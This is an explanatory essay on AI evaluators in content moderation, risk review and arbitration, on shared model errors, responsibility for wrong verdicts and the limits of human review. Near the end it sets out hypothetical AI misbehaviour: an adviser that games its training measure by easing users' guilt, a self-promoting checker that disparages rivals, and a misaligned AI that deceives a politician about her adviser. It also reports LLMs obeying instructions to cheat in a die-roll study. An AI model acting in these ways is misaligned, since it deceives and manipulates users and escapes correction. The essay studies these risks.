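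Meta publishes the precision of its removals. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. By the end of June 2026, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The rise on Instagram would fit with LLMs making fewer mistakes than people, but the figures don't separate LLM decisions from those made by people and older software. Meta may instead have become more cautious. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* pointed out that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. If the posts it leaves up are the doubtful ones, its precision will rise too.

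In March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would also help to estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms. The next report showed adult nudity on Facebook falling from about 0.10% to about 0.07%, a drop Meta credited to LLMs. If similar models both remove posts and measure what is left, a kind of abuse that they fail to recognise will stay up without appearing in the figures.

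The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded soon after the March announcement with *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. They urged Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. A convincing test would have LLMs and ordinary reviewers judge the same random sample of posts in each language. An independent panel would then assess the decisions without knowing which came from the software.

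### Learning from human decisions

Meta's models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, which heise online reports included decisions on appeals. A model can make fewer mistakes than the people it learned from. For example, if each reviewer makes careless mistakes on a random tenth of posts, a model that learns what reviewers usually decide about each kind of post will mostly avoid those mistakes.

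A model trained on reviewers' decisions will also learn their common mistakes. If most reviewers removed a word that gay men use jokingly among themselves because they mistook it for a slur, the model will remove it too, perhaps more consistently. A test that compares the model with experienced reviewers who share the misunderstanding would count those removals as correct.

Decisions on appeals are probably better than first decisions, because someone has reviewed the post again. But they cover only posts whose authors appealed, so the data leave out people who didn't understand the notice or assumed nobody would read their appeal.

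A model trained on the Miami asylum decisions would have the same problem. It might approve Colombian applications at a rate somewhere between the 5% of one judge and the 88% of another. Applicants' chances would no longer depend on which judge they were assigned, but no one could tell from the training data whether the model's rate was right.

### Product risk review

Meta used to have human reviewers assess its products before launch. They asked, for example, whether a new feature could violate privacy or harm children, and an update could not reach users until they approved it. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that up to 90% of these risk assessments would soon be automated. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements. The teams would then verify for themselves that they had met the requirements.

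Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit the results. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, published the company's own account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, in March 2026. It describes software that fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Protti writes that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy.

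| | Internal documents that NPR reported in May 2025 | Protti's account in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Identifies risks and sets requirements, usually at once | Prepares forms, flags risks and suggests fixes |
| Who checks an ordinary project | The team that built it | Experts, though he does not say how closely |
| When people do a full review | When a project involves new risks, or the team asks | When a case is new or could have serious effects |

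The main disagreement is about ordinary projects. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and Protti doesn't say what share of them an expert checks. His stated aim is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which is close to what NPR reported. Meta also has fewer people to do the checking, having reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams in October 2025. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a memo in which Protti linked the cuts to automation.

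Neither account gives an error rate, and one would be hard to calculate. Somebody can recheck a removed post the next day, but a feature that helps strangers contact teenagers may do its damage months later, and nobody can be sure that a human reviewer would have prevented it. Software that scans code early may well catch problems that an overworked reviewer would miss in a finished product.

A former Meta executive told NPR that products would now launch with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition. Software can list a feature's risks, but the people who read the list want to launch the feature. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that some past self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks. He added that product teams are not privacy experts and that Meta evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch products. An automated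 review might be more accurate than the human reviewers it replaces and still prevent less harm if it has less power to stop a launch.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs private proceedings in which an arbitrator, rather than a court, settles a dispute. In November 2025 it opened an AI arbitrator for two-party construction cases decided on documents alone, as the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced. The software therefore never has to judge whether a witness is lying. It learned from human arbitrators' reasoning in past AAA construction cases, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025).

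American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure:

1. Both parties, who must have agreed to use the system, submit their claims and evidence.
2. The software summarises what they submitted, and they confirm that the summary is accurate.
3. The software analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award.

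If the software gets a builder's argument wrong, the builder can correct it in the second step, before it affects the decision. A Facebook user may find out that an LLM misinterpreted a joke only after the post has been removed. The AAA's customers also choose to use the system, and either side can insist on ordinary arbitration instead.

A fact sheet from the American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20–25% for its AI arbitrator. These figures can't come from awards in customers' disputes, because the fact sheet dates from October 2025, a month before the system opened. As of March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's review. How much the human arbitrator adds will depend on how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts, which could not yet be measured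 without any awards.

Good results here would also be only weak evidence about moral judgement, because moral questions often arise where nobody has agreed on terms. A builder and a client who disagree about a late delivery usually have a contract that sets out what each owed, but there is usually no such agreement when a man asks an old friend for a third loan.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

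Courts and ethics committees often deal with human error by having several people decide a case. Suppose three reviewers each make the wrong decision 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three decision-makers each err in 10% of cases, independently of one another, their majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If they are instead three copies of a model that always give the same answer as each other, their majority is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single copy.

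Human reviewers share biases too. They may have grown up in the same culture, and at a platform they work from the same manual. Changes in how a platform manages its reviewers can also alter many people's judgements at once. For example, measured bullying and harassment on Facebook rose in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed the increases in several categories largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

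Suppose one post in ten is misleading in a way that fools most people. Each reviewer misjudges 55% of these posts and 5% of the others, for an overall error rate of 10%. A majority vote of three such reviewers misjudges about 57% of the misleading posts and 0.7% of the rest.

| Who decides (each wrong 10% of the time) | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Three people whose mistakes are unrelated | 2.8% |
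| Three people with some shared blind spots | 6.4% |
| Three copies of one model | 10% |

A model that made 13% fewer mistakes than one of these reviewers would be wrong 8.7% of the time. That is better than one reviewer but worse than the majority vote of three, even if the three share blind spots. A fair comparison therefore depends on how many people review each case. A platform that has one person look at each post in a hurry gains nothing from its reviewers' independence. When Meta measures its own precision, it may have two people label a post and a third settle any disagreement, which gives the same result as a majority vote of three.

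Using models from different companies gives limited protection against error because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

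Shared errors do more harm when many institutions rely on the same model. If five platforms each wrongly ban 10% of pottery sellers, and do so independently, about one seller in 100,000 loses her account on all five, compared with one in ten if the platforms all use the same model in the same way. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same individuals. Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder. The switch may make Meta less likely to repeat another platform's mistakes, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that much of the overlap in errors would remain.

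A shared model can do harm even if it is more accurate than the alternatives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm may do better by adopting the most accurate ranking algorithm, whatever the others do. But if they all adopt it, they may hire worse people overall, because a good applicant it underrates no longer gets a second opinion from a firm that judges differently. Competition won't correct this, because no firm gains by switching alone.

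A known fault is easier to repair in one model than in thousands of reviewers who have learned to misread a phrase, because a company can correct software everywhere at once but has to retrain each reviewer. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals on Meta's platforms, but only for what Meta called a very brief period. In both cases, someone first has to notice the mistake, which is harder when the model's errors look like ordinary decisions than when wrongful removals suddenly double.

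## Who answers for a wrong verdict, and whether human review works

Suppose Hannah, a potter, sells her work through a single online platform. One November she posts, "My studio rent is due on Friday. If this batch doesn't sell, I'll have to close." This is true. The platform's AI evaluator flags the post for false urgency and an appeal to guilt, a moderator confirms the flag, and the platform closes her account. She appeals and gets the account back three weeks later, having missed much of the Christmas trade.

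Hannah wants to know who is to blame. The candidates are the company that developed the detector, the platform that deployed it, the moderator and the appeals team.

### Knowledge and control

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only if they knew the particular facts surrounding their action and could freely choose to act otherwise. With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets these conditions. If a man burns down his house with a working candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

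Matthias thought that machines that learn break this arrangement. He imagined a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, who misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and neither could the building's owner. Matthias called such cases a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine has done harm and nobody had enough control over it to be fairly held responsible for the harm.

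One of Matthias's examples is close to Hannah's case. Software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images almost never misses a cancer, but it raises more false alarms as a result. Matthias does not blame the programmer for these, since shifting errors towards the less dangerous kind was the best anyone could do. It is much less obvious that overlooking a pushy sales post is worse than closing an honest seller's account, so whoever set the detector's threshold made a debatable choice and can be asked to defend it.

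The developer of Hannah's detector also knows more than the lift's manufacturer did. Matthias was mainly worried about machines that keep learning while in use. An LLM usually does not change between updates, so a developer can test the same version that customers will run. The developer can learn from those tests how often the detector goes wrong, but not that it will go wrong about Hannah. Matthias denies that such statistics settle who is responsible. But people often deserve blame for harm to someone they could not have named in advance. A food company that knows one jar in a thousand contains glass cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not know which customer would open it. The developer shares the blame if it never tested the detector on sellers' posts or hid the results.

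The platform knows even more, and it chose the penalty. When 1% of messages are manipulative, about 85% of the illustrative detector's flags are wrong. A platform that closes accounts based on these flags knows that most of the people it punishes have done nothing wrong, and it could choose a milder response at any time.

The moderator can reject the flag but knows almost nothing about the case. If she has 600 posts to review in four hours, she has 24 seconds for each, and nothing on her screen shows whether Hannah's rent is really due. The appeals team is the first to hear from Hannah, who can send them her landlord's letter. If they ignore it, they are plainly at fault. But they can only restore her account, not the Christmas sales she lost, and they never see the cases of sellers who did not appeal.

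So Hannah's case leaves little gap in responsibility. It fits well with Kiener's argument in *AI and Responsibility* that AI tends to produce an abundance of responsibility. Her practical difficulty is that each of the four parties can say that the other three are responsible.

A real gap in responsibility could still open if everyone had been careful. The developer might have tested thoroughly, the platform set a cautious threshold, and the moderator had plenty of time but still misread the post. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that such a gap need not be a problem. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm through no fault of his own. Nobody blames him, and society bears the cost. A platform could likewise pay the seller for sales lost to a rare blameless mistake, without looking for a culprit.

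### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another way to close the responsibility gap is for someone to volunteer to answer for the harm. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, proposed "blank check" responsibility for military robots. A person of sufficiently high standing would agree beforehand to answer for whatever the robots did, even if that agreement were the person's only connection to the harm. In their account, the person accepts responsibility for the machine's unpredictable behaviour in exchange for the prestige of high office. A platform could write the same term into the contract of its head of safety.

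Signing a document may not make someone deserve punishment for an event they could neither foresee nor prevent. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejects the idea that a commander can and must accept liability to blame and punishment in advance. He thinks people can instead make themselves answerable, either before or after the harm. That would suit Hannah, who probably cares less about seeing an executive punished than about having someone who must explain what happened and put it right.

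Accepting responsibility in advance also gives a company a reason to test its detector, but only if the company has to pay when a verdict is wrong. A promise to "take full responsibility" without compensation doesn't give it that reason.

Courts can hold a deployer responsible whether or not it accepts responsibility. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a federal judge in New York ruled on the termination of more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. DOGE officials had used ChatGPT to pick grants. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), they pasted in grant descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience for visitors.

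According to the Miami Herald, a former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined DEI in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The court treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own and did not accept this ignorance as an excuse, though it might look like one on Matthias's conditions. McMahon found that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to make them.

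The case was easy in one respect, because the question officials put to ChatGPT was itself unconstitutional. A court would find it harder to assign responsibility if the instructions had been lawful and the model had misapplied them. The ruling also would not help Hannah against a private platform, because the constitutional rights at issue bind only governments.

### Blame and the nearest person

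In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that blame for accidents involving automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what the system did. Her cases included the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. On Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for. Elish's term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

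In a later example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had reportedly been streaming a television programme on her phone, so she was partly to blame, but she had not designed a job that required her to watch a car drive itself for hours.

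Elish studied only a few cases, so her work cannot show how often this happens. But it suggests a reason to be suspicious when a company responds to criticism of its AI evaluator by adding a human reviewer. The log for Hannah's post will record that a moderator confirmed the flag, but probably not that the moderator had 24 seconds to do so.

### How delegation changes the person who delegates

So far the platform's managers have been careless at worst. Experiments suggest that putting a machine between people and the results of their choices may also make them behave worse.

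Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people for "Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour", which *Nature* published in 2025. In the basic task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to specify what a machine should report for each roll, about 75% were. Others only had to set a dial that ran from maximising accuracy to maximising profit, and 12% to 16% of them were honest.

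The dial let people get the lies they wanted without lying themselves. In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or an LLM. The LLMs were far more likely than the human agents to follow instructions to cheat fully. Adding explicit prohibitions to the models' instructions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, each participant divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could choose to have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but around 35% of participants did so anyway, and they gave significantly less. A control group had the same options with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to isolate the effect of people seeing the AI as responsible.

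People chose for themselves whether to involve ChatGPT, and Tontrup and Sprigman found that prosocial people, who would feel worse about keeping the money, were more likely to do so than selfish people. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it. This fits the idea that they were using ChatGPT to ease their consciences.

Neither experiment involved judging anyone's conduct, and the stakes were a few dollars. Still, a platform manager who tells an AI evaluator to "be tough on pressure selling" is in much the same position as the participants with the dial. He may never have to decide that closing honest potters' accounts is acceptable to catch dishonest ones.

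### What the law gives a person who has been flagged

In the European Union, Hannah could rely on two laws that already apply. A third will cover some other AI verdicts but probably not hers.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Closing the account a potter depends on for her income is very likely significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but removing one of her posts may not be.

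The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this approach in a case about drivers Uber had cut off for alleged fraud, finding that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a detector's score could count as an automated decision if moderators nearly always follow it.

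Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a service that removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, to give the user clear and specific reasons, including the facts it relied on, the law or house rule it applied, and whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, and requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The Act therefore allows software to make the first decision alone and guarantees human involvement only for people who complain.

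Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, these duties now start on 2 December 2027.

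| Rule | Verdicts it covers | Verdicts it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as closing an account that someone lives on | Minor decisions, and decisions in which a person took a real part |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Removals, demotions and suspensions by hosting services | Warnings from a browser tool, and a chatbot's opinion of someone's behaviour |
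| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Appeals against those decisions, and appeals by people whose reports a platform rejected | Decisions by platforms that qualify as small businesses |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Listed uses, such as helping judges apply the law or monitoring employees' behaviour | Ordinary content moderation and most consumer tools |

Article 14 would probably apply to an employer that used a detector to find manipulative messages among its staff. It would not apply to Hannah's platform, because the Act does not list content moderation as high-risk.

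None of these rules applies to private use. Suppose Hannah asks her sister for a loan, a chatbot persuades the sister that the request was manipulative, and the sister stops answering Hannah's calls. Nobody has to give Hannah a reason or hear her side, and she may never find out why the calls go unanswered.

### Whether reviewers overrule the machine

The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act all rely on human involvement as a safeguard. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in "The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms" (2022) and concluded from the research of the time that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. The policies might even make matters worse, because promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed software. Green proposed requiring agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the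 task and that there is evidence the planned oversight works.

Newer experiments give some idea of when human review works. For "Bias in the Loop" (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check annotations that an AI system had suggested. Some participants had to correct any error they flagged, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. That finding gives some support to the worry about platforms that ask moderators for a written justification only when they disagree with the AI. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did.

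In "No Thoughts Just AI" (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased towards one group, people followed them about 90% of the time. Without recommendations, they chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates, so the failure came from how they treated the advice.

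People do not always defer to AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 121 people considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Each person could choose among three AI advisers. The most popular, with 40% of choices, appealed to the person's own values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. When asked which adviser they would use for new tasks, people chose none of them 12% of the time if the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time if it would act on their behalf.

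Park and colleagues used hypothetical tasks and did not test whether anyone overruled bad advice. But their results suggest that people who choose to seek advice can welcome disagreement and are wary of handing over control. Moderators have no such choice, because their employer picks the adviser and decides how fast they work.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that a review is only a formality, though. Before the mass terminations, the head of the humanities endowment followed its advisory council's recommendations on grants more than 90% of the time, according to testimony that McMahon cites. He could reasonably do so because panels of experts and the agency's staff had already examined each application. If nobody had read the applications before him, the same rate might suggest that his review was a formality.

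### A review of flagged contracts

In his case study of a public authority that terminates contracts, Mühlhoff argues that an interface and an institution's description of its procedures can hide how much judgement the institution has delegated. The prompts reveal more because they record which judgements people left to the model.

One such process, at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), is publicly documented in unusual detail. The VA runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. In 2025 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code of an AI tool that a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had written to find contracts the department could cancel. Lavingia had no experience of government or health care, and he finished the first version on his second day. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that they could be cancelled.

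ProPublica found that the tool sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. The model's instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but they did not explain how the VA works. In one case the model filled in every field about a contract as "not found" but flagged it anyway, on the assumption that it was for administrative support. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

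Lavingia had also added clarifications to the prompt after earlier errors. All the clarifications ProPublica found dealt with cases where the tool had flagged too few contracts. He thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that the tool was not aggressive enough.

Lavingia defended the process by saying that he simply gave the list to VA employees and that no contract ended "without human review". The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. Review caught some mistakes. The tool had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, and Lavingia said VA staff later corrected such errors.

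Those errors were easy to spot, but deciding whether a hospital needs a contract takes someone who knows the hospital. Such people seem to have had little say. Employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, when DOGE was already choosing contracts to cancel, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract. An email from that period limited each justification to 255 characters.

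ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. Reviewers may have read these contracts and agreed with the flags, or they may have approved the cancellations without proper checks. Nobody outside the VA can tell which, partly because the VA has not published a reliable list of cancelled contracts. According to ProPublica, Democrats on the Senate committee that oversees the VA counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had disclosed.

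Six people could have properly reviewed all 2,000 contracts in about a month, spending half an hour on each (1,000 hours in total).

### When review catches errors

Review helps only if reviewers can tell wrong flags from right ones. Suppose the illustrative detector examines 100,000 messages, 1,000 of them manipulative, and a moderator checks all 5,850 messages it flags.

| What the moderator does | Innocent messages still flagged | Manipulative messages still flagged | Share of remaining flags that are right |
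|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 4,950 | 900 | 15% |
| Rejects one flag in ten at random | 4,455 | 810 | 15% |
| Rejects 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones | 990 | 810 | 45% |

The second moderator disagrees with the AI hundreds of times, and an auditor would take this as a sign of independent judgement, but the flags that remain are no more trustworthy. The third moderator is very good at the job, yet more than half of the flags she upholds are wrong. Even skilled review is a poor basis for closing accounts when manipulation is rare.

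The evidence suggests that reviewers come closest to the third moderator under these conditions:

1. **They know something the AI does not.** In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. A moderator who sees only the text that the detector saw has little to add.
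2. **They form a view first.** Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system in 2024. Wrong advice did more damage to their accuracy when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.
3. **Disagreeing is no more work than agreeing.** Beck and colleagues' participants accepted more errors when flagging one meant having to correct it.
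4. **They have enough time.** At 24 seconds each, one moderator could check the 5,850 flags in a 39-hour week. At five minutes each, the same work would take about 12 weeks.
5. **They can make their decision stick.** VA employees who could not find out who was cancelling a contract had nobody to persuade.
6. **The AI does not choose everything they see.** Strydom (2026), in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, describes a law firm's AI assistant that turns away a caller 80 days after her dismissal. In New Zealand she has 90 days to raise a grievance, and no lawyer ever learns that she rang. Strydom recommends auditing a sample of cases that leans towards the rejected ones. For a manipulation detector, reviewers would also need to read some complaints from users whose reports it had dismissed.
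7. **Someone measures their performance.** Planting known errors among the flags would supply the kind of evidence Green wanted before deployment.

Meeting all these conditions for every flag would be expensive. A platform could reduce the cost by asking the seller before it acts. If it had hidden Hannah's post for a day and asked her whether the rent was really due, she could have sent the landlord's letter then, and the moderator would have had the one fact she needed.

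## What happens when an AI system's verdicts go unchecked

The moderator who reviews Hannah's post can catch a wrong verdict about Hannah. She is much less likely to notice that the detector has learned the wrong idea of pressure selling, because the mistake is spread across thousands of verdicts that each look reasonable on their own. Unless somebody compares the detector's standards with the ones the platform intended, the mistake can last for years, and other systems can learn it.

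### Where an evaluator's standards come from

Evaluators that learn from past decisions pick up reviewers' common mistakes. Their judgements also depend on which question people answered when labelling the examples. Suppose a platform bans aggressive messages. It could ask workers "Is this message aggressive?" or "Does this message break our rule against aggression?" A worker might call a sarcastic reply aggressive without thinking that anyone should remove it. Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that models trained on answers to factual questions gave significantly different judgements from models trained on answers about the rule. According to MIT News, the models trained on factual answers are often harsher than people would be. A company that reuses old factual labels to train a judge may therefore enforce a stricter rule than the one it wrote.

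Developers also train models using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns to predict which one they would choose. The developer then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these ratings do not express preferences at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will give an opinion on something they have never thought about, and may give a different one a few months later. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, so those verdicts depended on whose ratings the developer counted. The remaining raters were not necessarily right, since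 a person can be consistently unfair.

Majority voting can also under-represent whole social groups, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes. If eight of ten raters find a joke about a religion harmless and the two who belong to that religion object, the majority label is "harmless", and a reward model trained on that label gets no information about the objection.

Written principles are an alternative to all this rating. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described a way to train a model on them:

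1. A model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. It criticised each answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from a list, and rewrote the answer.
3. The researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers.
4. A model then compared pairs of the new model's answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness in the next round of training, although people still rated helpfulness.

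The researchers chose the list's roughly ten principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way. They hoped outsiders would find a short list easier to understand than tens of thousands of ratings. They also warned that automating more of the process might make decisions harder to see.

Anthropic has since developed the method considerably. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes this as a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. Anthropic says that Claude uses the constitution to write training material and rank possible responses, and that this material can be used to train later versions of Claude. The company also asked earlier versions for comments while drafting the constitution. It warns of a gap between how it intends the models to behave and how they actually behave.

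Somebody still has to interpret the principles. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three leading models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published rules. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time. By majority verdict, all five OpenAI models had a compliance problem in 9.7% of the scenarios where their answers differed most. If one judge's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

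Part of the trouble was that the rules sometimes contradicted each other. In one test request, an employee wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. A principle of doing what users ask favours writing it, but a principle of honesty counts against it. Whoever applies the two principles has to rank them, and so has what *Mind the Gap* (2026) calls substantial discretion.

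Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, gave several models the same principles and asked which of two chatbot answers each principle favoured. Different models agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company could therefore change many verdicts by replacing the model that applies its published constitution, without changing the text.

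### Epistemic misalignment

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) identifies two main risks from tools that help people work out what is true. It calls one of them epistemic misalignment, meaning that a tool steers its users' beliefs away from the truth in ways they do not notice. An AI adviser for families deciding how to care for an elderly parent shows how this could happen:

1. The developers want the adviser to help people see the decision clearly, but they have no answer key for such decisions.
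2. They train it on something they can measure, namely whether users say that a conversation made things clearer.
3. Many users feel that things are clearer when they feel less guilty. The adviser learns to reduce guilt, whether or not the guilt was deserved.
4. Users adopt its conclusions and rate it highly, and the developers take the ratings as proof that it works.
5. Further training makes it even better at reducing guilt.

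This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. It differs from sycophancy because the adviser might tell a user something she does not want to hear and still leave her feeling absolved.

Forethought is less worried about AI tools that forecast events, because anyone can later check whether the events happened. It is most worried about conceptual questions, where people are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified something or only felt satisfying. In its largest example, people misled by their tools might hand the future to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreat ones that deserve moral concern.

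### Trust lock-in

The other main risk Forethought describes is trust lock-in, in which people keep trusting a tool that doesn't deserve their trust because it is already widely used and recommends itself. For example, a free news-checking tool that comes installed in most browsers could keep its users' trust this way even if it were unreliable.

1. It was the first such tool to work tolerably well, so schools and phone makers adopted it.
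2. People take its popularity as a sign that it is reliable.
3. A better tool appears. When users ask the old one whether they should switch, it praises itself and lists its rival's mistakes. Wherever the two disagree, it counts the rival as wrong.
4. Few people switch, and the rival cannot afford to keep improving.

Lock-in can happen without anyone being malicious, although someone with a political agenda could build such a tool on purpose. The old tool might also be accurate on most subjects. Lock-in is a problem because people would have no easy way to find out where the tool is wrong.

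Useful advice can make people less careful. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a hypothetical politician who ignores an AI system's warning about an infrastructure bill. Her state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and she learns to listen to the system. Later it tells her, falsely, that her longtime adviser is working against her. Six other sources agree, but all of them trace back to the same system.

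The post assumes that an AI system is trying to deceive the politician. An honest mistake could spread in the same way if a staff memo, a think-tank report and a newspaper column all relied on one model. She would think she had checked the claim with several people.

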